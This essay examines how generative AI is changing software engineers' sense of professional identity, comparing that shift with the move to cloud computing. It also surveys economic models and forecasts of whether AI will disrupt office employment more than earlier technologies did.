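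Interviews suggest that junior and senior engineers feel threatened by AI in different ways. Melegati summarises a study by Schmitt and co-authors, who interviewed 11 engineers at one large software company. Junior engineers felt that AI threatened their ownership of the work and their sense of agency, while senior engineers felt that it threatened their responsibility for the code and their control over it. For example, a junior might wonder whether a working program is their own achievement, and a senior might worry about being answerable for a program that nobody on the team understands. Because the sample was small and came from one employer, the study shows that both concerns exist but not how common they are.

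*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) found similar doubts among 13 interns and junior developers. They said that AI made them more independent in tasks they had already mastered, but they were unsure how much of that independence was theirs. They readily agreed that developers in general were becoming dependent on AI, but denied that they were themselves. They still consulted senior colleagues, but to ask whether an answer was correct rather than how to find one. Some senior engineers in *From Junior to Senior* worry that people who learn this way will not develop intuition about what might have gone wrong in a program.

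People at Anthropic drew opposite conclusions about themselves from the same change. An engineer who had been programming for 25 years called it "the end of an era for me", because feeling competent at coding was a core part of their job satisfaction. Another had expected to feel scared or bored, but realised that they had always enjoyed coding for what it made possible. Some solve problems without Claude to keep their skills sharp. In Petriglieri's terms, the second engineer has changed what their professional identity means, while those who practise without Claude are protecting theirs.

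Practising by hand also helps engineers keep the coding skills they need to supervise Claude. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which engineers may lose those skills by relying on Claude. While they still have them, they can tell themselves that their expertise matters because someone has to notice when Claude is wrong. One security engineer said that Claude had proposed a solution that was clever in a dangerous way, and that only an experienced person would have recognised the danger.

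### Product developers and radiologists

The experiment at Procter & Gamble is one of the few sources on how people outside software feel about working with generative AI, and its results were much more positive. Employees rated their enthusiasm, energy and excitement before and after the task. People working alone with the chatbot improved more on these ratings than people working alone without it, and at least as much as those with a human partner. Anxiety and frustration fell. However, people with AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth, even though their proposals were better on average.

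This doesn't contradict the evidence from software, because mood during a workshop is different from professional identity. Like the front-desk staff who became loan consultants at the German bank, each participant had the pleasant experience of gaining some of another profession's skill. But AI had also made each participant's own expertise available to someone else. That could become unpleasant once colleagues stop asking them for advice, and the workshop was too short for anyone to notice such a change.

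Radiologists are a closer match for software developers, since evaluating a system's reading of a scan is much like reviewing code instead of writing it. But radiologists are better protected, because payment rules still reserve the final reading for them. This preserves their discretion and prevents outsiders from taking over the work. A developer's authority over AI-written code depends on the employer.

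### Comparing AI with the cloud

Cloud providers took over buying, installing and repairing servers, and left administrators to manage accounts, security and costs. Nobody recorded whether administrators were proud of the work they lost. Some may have been glad to stop carrying servers into racks, while others may have felt about their machines the way the programmer of 25 years felt about code.

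Mali and colleagues cite a survey of 481 programmers, who most enjoyed implementing new features and were least willing to delegate it. At Anthropic, the share of Claude Code use that went on new features rose from 14 to 37 per cent between February and August 2025. AI also takes away drudgery, and Anthropic's staff said that 44 per cent of the work they did with Claude consisted of tasks they would not have enjoyed. But AI is now also doing some of the work that programmers most wanted to keep, and there is no comparable evidence that cloud computing did the same.

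AI also affects many more occupations. The cloud mainly changed roles in IT departments and among the developers who took over some of their work, although business managers could now buy software themselves. Generative AI has reached most American occupations, but most of that use is shallow. Drafting emails with a chatbot changes a sales manager's role less than the closing of a server room changes a system administrator's. But even if software developers were the only people whose central task had changed, they would be a much larger group than system administrators, whom they outnumber by more than five to one in the United States.

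The roles that cloud computing created took years to settle and never became entirely standard, as the hundreds of job titles in advertisements show. But the division of work between customer and provider was fairly stable. An administrator who moved a database to a rented server in 2015 could check the contract to see who would install updates, and could expect the same arrangement the following year.

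The division of work between developers and AI models shifts within months. The longest run of actions Claude Code took before an engineer at Anthropic had to step in averaged about 10 in February 2025 and about 21 in August. Engineers said they kept design decisions for themselves, yet design and planning rose from 1 to 10 per cent of Claude Code use over the same six months. Some called the limit of what they delegate a "moving target". *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* reports that practitioners elsewhere were distressed because new routines became obsolete before they could master them. Developers who redefine their profession as designing systems may have to redefine it again the next year.

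Administrators who wanted to move into cloud work could earn certificates, such as those Microsoft sold, to show employers and colleagues that they had turned old skills into new ones. Companies can also issue certificates for AI skills, but these will reassure people less if the material goes out of date before they have mastered it.

Role models may be scarcer too. Administrators moving to the cloud could study Google's site reliability engineers, who already did the new kind of work well. Melegati suggests that developers adapting to AI may lack such examples because the tools are so new. Junior developers can watch senior ones, as Ibarra's consultants did, but those seniors learned to judge code by writing it for years. One senior engineer at Anthropic said that a beginner would now need deliberate effort to develop the same ability. In late 2025 the company was still considering new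 career paths for its own staff, so firms with less experience of AI probably hadn't settled on any either.

### Whether earlier changes look orderly only in hindsight

People who think AI is an ordinary technology can reply that the shift to cloud computing seems orderly only in hindsight. There is good evidence for this, since IT departments and librarians were both confused while their roles were changing, and a neat account of old and new roles came only later.

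Several engineers at Anthropic compare AI to the move from machine instructions to higher-level languages. One was glad to have learned low-level operations but did not find doing them emotionally important. Another pointed out that most engineers lost a deep understanding of computer memory in that move. Few programmers now mourn that loss, and the next generation may care just as little about writing code by hand.

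This reply answers any argument that relies only on confusion. Anxious interviews, unclear job titles and a shortage of role models are to be expected in the early years of any large change, and four years after ChatGPT's launch it is still early. The reply is weaker against arguments based on differences in the task itself. Developers kept writing code after the move to the cloud, and that fact doesn't depend on hindsight.

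Ilya Levin argues in *The Vibe-Automation of Automation* that with every earlier programming tool, a person specified what should happen and the machine carried it out exactly. With generative AI, the user guides a system whose behaviour nobody can fully predict and then judges the result. Cloud computing belongs with the older tools on this view, because a configuration file that describes fifty servers should produce the same fifty servers each time. An administrator who learned to write such files could still take pride in being exact.

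Levin's distinction fits the drop in developers' sense of control that Mali and colleagues measured, but it doesn't establish that generative AI is uniquely hard on people's professional identity. An automated system that didn't generate content also distressed the experienced loan consultants, so losing discretion to an opaque system seems to be enough to cause distress.

The move to the cloud may also seem less distressing in hindsight than it was, because researchers who studied IT departments interviewed managers who still had jobs there. They did not hear from administrators who had left, bitter that years of expertise had gone to waste. Developers who are unhappy about AI are talking to researchers now, often while still employed, so their distress will be much better documented, whether or not it is greater.

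No study measures both changes on the same scale. The best people to ask would be those who have been through both, such as a system administrator who became a cloud engineer and now directs AI agents. Researchers could ask them to rate the same statements about focus, control and colleagues for each change. But they would remember 2012 less clearly than this year, so even this comparison would probably make AI look like the greater upheaval.

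## Could AI break the pattern of earlier technologies?

In 1965 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Chicago Booth Review notes that neither these machines nor the collapse in employment that others predicted arrived when expected. New technologies did take over many tasks, but employment recovered because lower prices attracted more buyers, displaced workers moved to other occupations, and new tasks appeared that only people could do.

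AI would break the pattern if it closed those routes. Employment figures can't yet settle whether it will, because they show little effect outside entry-level hiring, so the debate depends on theory and on how AI's abilities are developing.

### Tasks that nobody can write down

Talamas (2025), in slides on the Bank of Spain's website, calls AI a fundamentally new automation technology because machines are no longer confined to routine tasks. Before AI, knowledge that people couldn't write down was a major economic bottleneck. For example, an insurance claims handler who could sense that a story didn't add up was worth paying well because nobody could turn that sense into a program.

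Those who expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies now point to a different boundary, the one between verifiable and open-ended tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two. Tests can check a program, but no test can establish whether a research question was worth asking. In one of their evaluations, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by AI agents.

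Much office work lies between those extremes, and AI already does a lot of it. Researchers at MIT FutureTech took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET and had people with expertise in the work judge AI's attempts. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* (2026) reports that, across more than 60,000 judgements, AI could complete between 50 and 75 per cent of the tasks without edits. Because people rather than software judged the answers, AI is evidently useful well beyond work that a computer can check.

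The raters saw only isolated pieces of work, though, and an employee also has to learn how a particular firm operates. The podcaster Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. A new employee picks up unwritten knowledge over months, and a model that can't do this needs someone to keep explaining things to it. But Patel expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 2030, so this limit could be short-lived.

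### Fewer places to move to

Dialling replaced telephone operators but did not affect typing or waiting at tables, so young women could take those jobs instead. AI affects many office occupations at once, so a copywriter who retrains as a paralegal or bookkeeper will encounter the same software in the new job.

Althoff and Reichardt (2025) argue in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* that AI could make it easier to change occupation. They used long-running survey data on Americans' careers to estimate how manual, social, mathematical, technical and verbal skills affect what people can earn in each occupation. Then they had language models estimate how AI would change each task. AI can automate or augment a task, but it can also simplify it by lowering the skill a person needs. If drafting a contract requires a verbal skill of 70 out of 100, and AI reduces that to 40,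 people with a verbal skill between 40 and 70 can now compete for the work.

In Althoff and Reichardt's model, average wages rise by 24 per cent. Pay in the bottom half of the distribution rises by over 40 per cent, while pay at the top hardly changes. Architects, engineers and executives earn less because more people can do their jobs. Althoff and Reichardt estimate that about 8 per cent of the predicted long-run effects had appeared by mid-2025.

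However, every worker in this model always has an occupation. Workers displaced by AI may have to accept a different job or lower pay, but they never become unemployed. The model is therefore useful for working out who gains if displaced workers can always find another job, but it can't show that those jobs will exist.

Other economists expect new jobs where customers value human work for its own sake. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics describes Alex Imas's argument for this in *The task is not the job*, published in Silicon Continent. Farming's share of American workers fell from 40 per cent in 1900 to under 2 per cent now, and people spent a smaller share of their income on food as they grew richer. If AI makes office work cheap, Imas expects spending to move towards teaching, care, hospitality and live performance. In one experiment, the premium people would pay for an exclusive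 good fell by half when a machine had made it.

Imas may well be right about spending, but an accountant who lost their job would need years of training to become a nurse. Manual work may not remain a safe alternative either. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who is fairly cautious about AI timelines, predicts that by 2027 AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

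### A machine that keeps improving

A cash machine could not do noticeably more of a teller's job a year after the bank installed it, but AI models gain abilities every few months. Developers already find that they can delegate more of their work to AI over time. If a career change takes three years, AI may have taken over much of the new role before the training ends.

The speed of the disruption depends partly on whether AI improves in jumps. The MIT researchers compare two patterns they call crashing waves and rising tides. In a crashing wave, AI might complete 95 per cent of one-hour tasks and only 5 per cent of one-day tasks, until a new model completes 95 per cent of both. Anyone whose job consists of one-day tasks is then suddenly exposed. In a rising tide, the success rate might rise from 70 to 78 per cent on the short tasks and from 55 to 63 per cent on the long ones.

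Their results fit a rising tide, which Matthias Mertens, who led the study, describes as "the water rising around everyone, step by step". This gives workers and employers some warning, but anyone hoping to move to an unaffected office job will have trouble finding one, because AI is improving at all of them together.

Gradual improvement in AI can also cause sudden changes in jobs. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps in which AI can do neighbouring steps as one unbroken chain. For example, a report might have five steps that each take a person 30 minutes, and a person might need 10 minutes to check each chain of AI work.

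| Steps AI can do | Person's time per report |
|---|---|
| None | 150 minutes |
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 50 minutes (30 for step 3, plus two checks) |
| All five | 10 minutes (one check) |

Learning the third step may be a small advance for AI, but it cuts the remaining labour by 80 per cent. An employer might hand over that step while a person is still better at it, because leaving it with a person breaks the chain and requires a second check. Firms would reach this point at different times, as cities did with dialling, so national figures could change gradually even if individual workplaces changed abruptly.

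### When AI does the new tasks as well

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's earlier model, employment could recover because new tasks went to people. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, considers an economy where AI can do those too. In it, people have developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to do every kind of valuable work with computing power, or "compute". The amount of any kind of work ω that gets done is:

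X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) / α(ω)

L is human labour, Q is the compute assigned to the work, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. If α is infinite, only people can do the work. Restrepo's conclusions depend on the assumptions that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work and that the total supply of compute grows without limit. Under these assumptions, AI can eventually do any newly invented task with a finite amount of compute.

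Restrepo divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. In his account, AI ends up doing all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

This seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, which suggests that people should specialise in whatever they do relatively well, even if AI does everything better. But if a bottleneck task were left to people alone, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew. The shortage would eventually make the task so expensive that it would be worth using compute for it as well.

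People can still earn a wage, because an hour of human work saves compute that has other uses. The value of that compute sets a ceiling on pay. Suppose that 100 workers each save one unit of compute, and each unit of compute produces one unit of output:

| Units of compute | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

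Workers are no poorer in the last row than in the first, but nearly all the income goes to whoever owns the computers. Restrepo also shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI, since otherwise they could set up a separate economy without it. This argument can fail if the separate economy would have to compete with AI for land or energy. Even if it holds, individual workers can still lose pay when AI learns the last task that only they could do, because their skills are no longer scarce. The drop is sudden if firms have plenty of compute and were only waiting for better algorithms, but the whole transition is more gradual if compute is scarce.

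Based on the figures Restrepo cites, this future seems distant. The world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain performs an estimated 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would therefore perform at least 80,000 times as many operations as all existing computers. However, brain operations are only a rough guide to how much compute a job needs, and better algorithms could greatly reduce that amount.

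Both assumptions can be challenged. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds higher automation costs for physical tasks and finds that labour can keep a positive share of income if people keep doing some of those tasks. In Restrepo's original model, high costs only delay the automation of bottleneck work, so labour keeps that share only if automating the remaining physical tasks stays prohibitively expensive no matter how much compute is available.

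Laws could also reserve some work for people. Signing an audit, for example, requires legal standing, which an AI can't get from more compute. By contrast, Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for a missing human touch, such as by providing a tireless therapist with superhuman skill.

AI's progress in 2026 made the first assumption more plausible for office work, though the rejected research papers suggest that it doesn't hold yet. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, also thinks AI may never take over much of today's work, because that work is supplementary and compute will have more valuable uses.

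### Jobs that hold together

People who expect continuity usually start from the difference between a task and a job. Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu develop the point in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*. Their related paper, *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (2026), models a job made up of two tasks. AI can either help a person with one task or do that task alone, leaving the person the other. If the tasks are easy to separate, the job is a weak bundle and AI narrows it. Employment can then fall if demand for the product responds little to its price. If the tasks are hard to separate, the job is a strong bundle. AI improves the work, but a person still provides the whole service.

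Garicano gives three reasons why tasks may be hard to separate. First, sometimes nobody knows in advance which tasks a customer will need, because a routine call about a fault may uncover a much harder problem. A Chinese customer service firm that had used its own AI model for two years still needed human agents, and a manager there said that switching between AI and people would cost too much. Second, doing one task sometimes improves another. For example, a radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better. Third, if AI drafts something that a person signs, it can be hard to tell whether the AI or the person caused a failure.

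Accountants are Garicano's best example. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 94 per cent probability that computers would automate the occupation. The United States now has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 5 per cent more by 2034. It expects the number of bookkeeping clerks, whose tasks are easier to separate, to fall by 6 per cent.

Travel agents are a less comforting example, because most of them lost out even though the job that survived was a strong bundle. Their number has fallen by more than 60 per cent from its peak during the dot-com boom. Those who remain moved into luxury and complicated trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025.

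*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that a strong bundle can also preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. Accounting software, for example, can protect senior clerks while replacing junior ones. Garicano accepts that AI is disrupting junior careers, so his disagreement with Amodei is narrower than it appears.

Better AI weakens the first of Garicano's reasons more than the others. Handing difficult calls to a person is expensive, but it is necessary only while AI can't handle them itself. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* reports that *Messy Jobs* sorts work into three tiers, and that AI is already starting to work on its own in the lowest. Nurses and shop managers are in the middle tier, where AI mostly can't do so yet, and entrepreneurs and senior managers are in the top tier.

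### The last human step

A step that people still do themselves can limit how much automation increases output. If AI does nine tenths of a job instantly and the last tenth takes a person as long as ever, each person can produce at most ten times as much. In *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (Lorica, 2026), Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, discusses how more AI-generated code doesn't mean more software releases.

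The step that AI leaves to people can also become more valuable. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* explains this with Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which one poorly done step reduces the value of the whole product. Suppose making a product takes ten steps, each with a quality between 0 and 1, and the product's value is those ten numbers multiplied together. If nine steps have a quality of 0.9, raising the tenth from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.039 to the value. If AI improves those nine steps to 0.99, the same improvement in the tenth adds 0.091. The improvement is then worth more than twice as much, so an employer has more reason to pay for someone who does the tenth step carefully.

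Neither calculation guarantees jobs. If each person produces ten times as much, buyers must want ten times as much to keep employment level. In Restrepo's model, workers lose this high value once AI can do the final step.

AI's progress in 2026 weakened this argument for continuity more than any other, because AI can now carry out longer sequences of steps without help. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task a model can complete with 80 per cent success, based on the time the task takes a person. The record was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a panel of experts what the record would be by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters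 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

### Who takes the blame, and how fast organisations change

Arguments about responsibility depend much less on what AI can do. Garicano points out that no contract covers everything. A building contract may set a completion date without specifying what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. Someone has to decide, and people accept the decision partly because they can sue, sack or publicly blame whoever made it. Courts, company registers and professional licences make it possible to hold people responsible in these ways, and AI has no equivalent.

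This is a good reason to expect a person to remain in charge, but not to expect many people to remain employed. If the law requires an accountant's signature, one accountant could sign what ten used to prepare, up to the amount one person could responsibly check. Laws can also change, and an AI company confident in its product could offer to pay for the product's mistakes. Most office occupations don't have rules like those that protect radiologists.

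Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but they think the pace will depend on people and organisations, which change more slowly than AI's capabilities. For example, AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They don't regard such delays as permanent, and want researchers to ask how drug testing could become faster.

Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave similar reasons for expecting slow effects. They cited the long delays before earlier technologies raised productivity, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Evidence on how employers have used AI so far supports their view. But slow change within organisations only delays a break from the earlier pattern. New firms can also design their work around AI from the start, without persuading anyone to give up an old role.

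### The forecasts side by side

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | May 2025 | Within one to five years, AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% |
| Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | October 2025 to February 2026 | 14% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030, with unemployment of about 6% if it happens |
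| The Institute's expert panel | April to May 2026 | 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it arrives, the median date is 2050 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | About a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029. Median date for full automation: 2040 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | More than a 50% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 |

Amodei's original forecast ran to May 2030 at the latest. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported a similar warning in November 2026, which would extend the deadline to late 2031. If each warning starts a new five-year period, the forecast can never be proved wrong, so it is fairest to hold Amodei to the first deadline. His company has also published scenarios for three levels of disruption in the American job market. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar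 jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes that loss as possible within four years.

The Institute's panel set a demanding standard for AGI, which must outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks. The experts gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen this century and, if it did, a 25 per cent chance that it would happen by 2039. Together, these estimates imply roughly a one-in-five chance by 2039.

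AI could disrupt employment long before it meets this definition, because employers don't need a machine that excels in every occupation. It could also meet the definition without displacing many people, since the system may cost up to five times as much as human labour. The panel answered in the spring, and within weeks Mythos nearly exceeded another of the panel's forecasts, so some members may already think 2050 is too late an estimate.

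Many of the economists expect powerful AI but still forecast a fairly normal economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) describes a rapid scenario in which AI in 2030 outperforms all software engineers, performs like a highly competent chief executive and runs robots in homes and factories. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2026) summary, the economists forecast that unemployment in that scenario would rise only from 4 to 6 per cent.

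The unemployment rate understates the fall in employment the economists expect, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In their rapid-progress scenario, participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, falls from 62.6 to 59.1 per cent by 2030. Combined with their unemployment forecast, this implies that the share of adults with a job falls from about 60 per cent to under 56. If unemployment rose to 10 per cent, the bottom of Amodei's range, and nobody stopped looking for work, that share would be about 56 per cent. The economists' forecast for rapid progress is therefore about as bad for employment as the milder end of Amodei's. But they consider rapid progress unlikely, and they attribute only about half of the long-run fall in participation to AI.

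Erdil and Kokotajlo, who works at the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, debated what AI will be able to do rather than its effect on jobs. They disagree mainly about whether AI can greatly speed up its own development without more computing power. If AI makes AI research more efficient, better models could design still better ones, and many years of progress might happen in months. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a feedback loop is too weak for high confidence. If Kokotajlo is right, AI might quickly overcome its weakness at learning on the job, which would undercut much of the argument that some steps will still need people. Laws and organisations could still slow the effect on employment.

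### What each side should expect by 2030

If Amodei is right, American unemployment should reach at least 10 per cent by May 2030, and about half of today's entry-level office jobs should be gone. The employment gap should also have spread from people in their early twenties to those in their thirties and forties. Studies that follow individuals should find that displaced office workers struggle to find other work, including in occupations that AI affects less.

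If Garicano and Kapoor's group are right, unemployment should stay within its usual range even as people use AI for much more of their work. The number of accountants should still be growing, and new occupations should employ a noticeable share of workers, as they did in earlier decades. Current employment figures don't test these predictions well, because people still use AI for only a small part of their working hours. The evidence would be far stronger if AI did a third of all office work and employment still held up.

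An outcome between these two is quite possible. Entry-level hiring could stay low while experienced workers keep their jobs, as Gans's model predicts. Total unemployment would then be only a little higher. Both Amodei and Garicano could find support for their views, Amodei in the missing junior jobs and Garicano in the surviving senior ones.

New occupations will provide an early test of Restrepo's theory. If AI does most of the work in occupations that appear after 2026, new occupations will be replacing lost jobs less effectively than they used to, even if unemployment is still low. If the theory is right, labour's share of income should also fall as computing power grows. But Restrepo's model gives no dates, so a stable job market in 2030 would count against Amodei's forecast without refuting the model.
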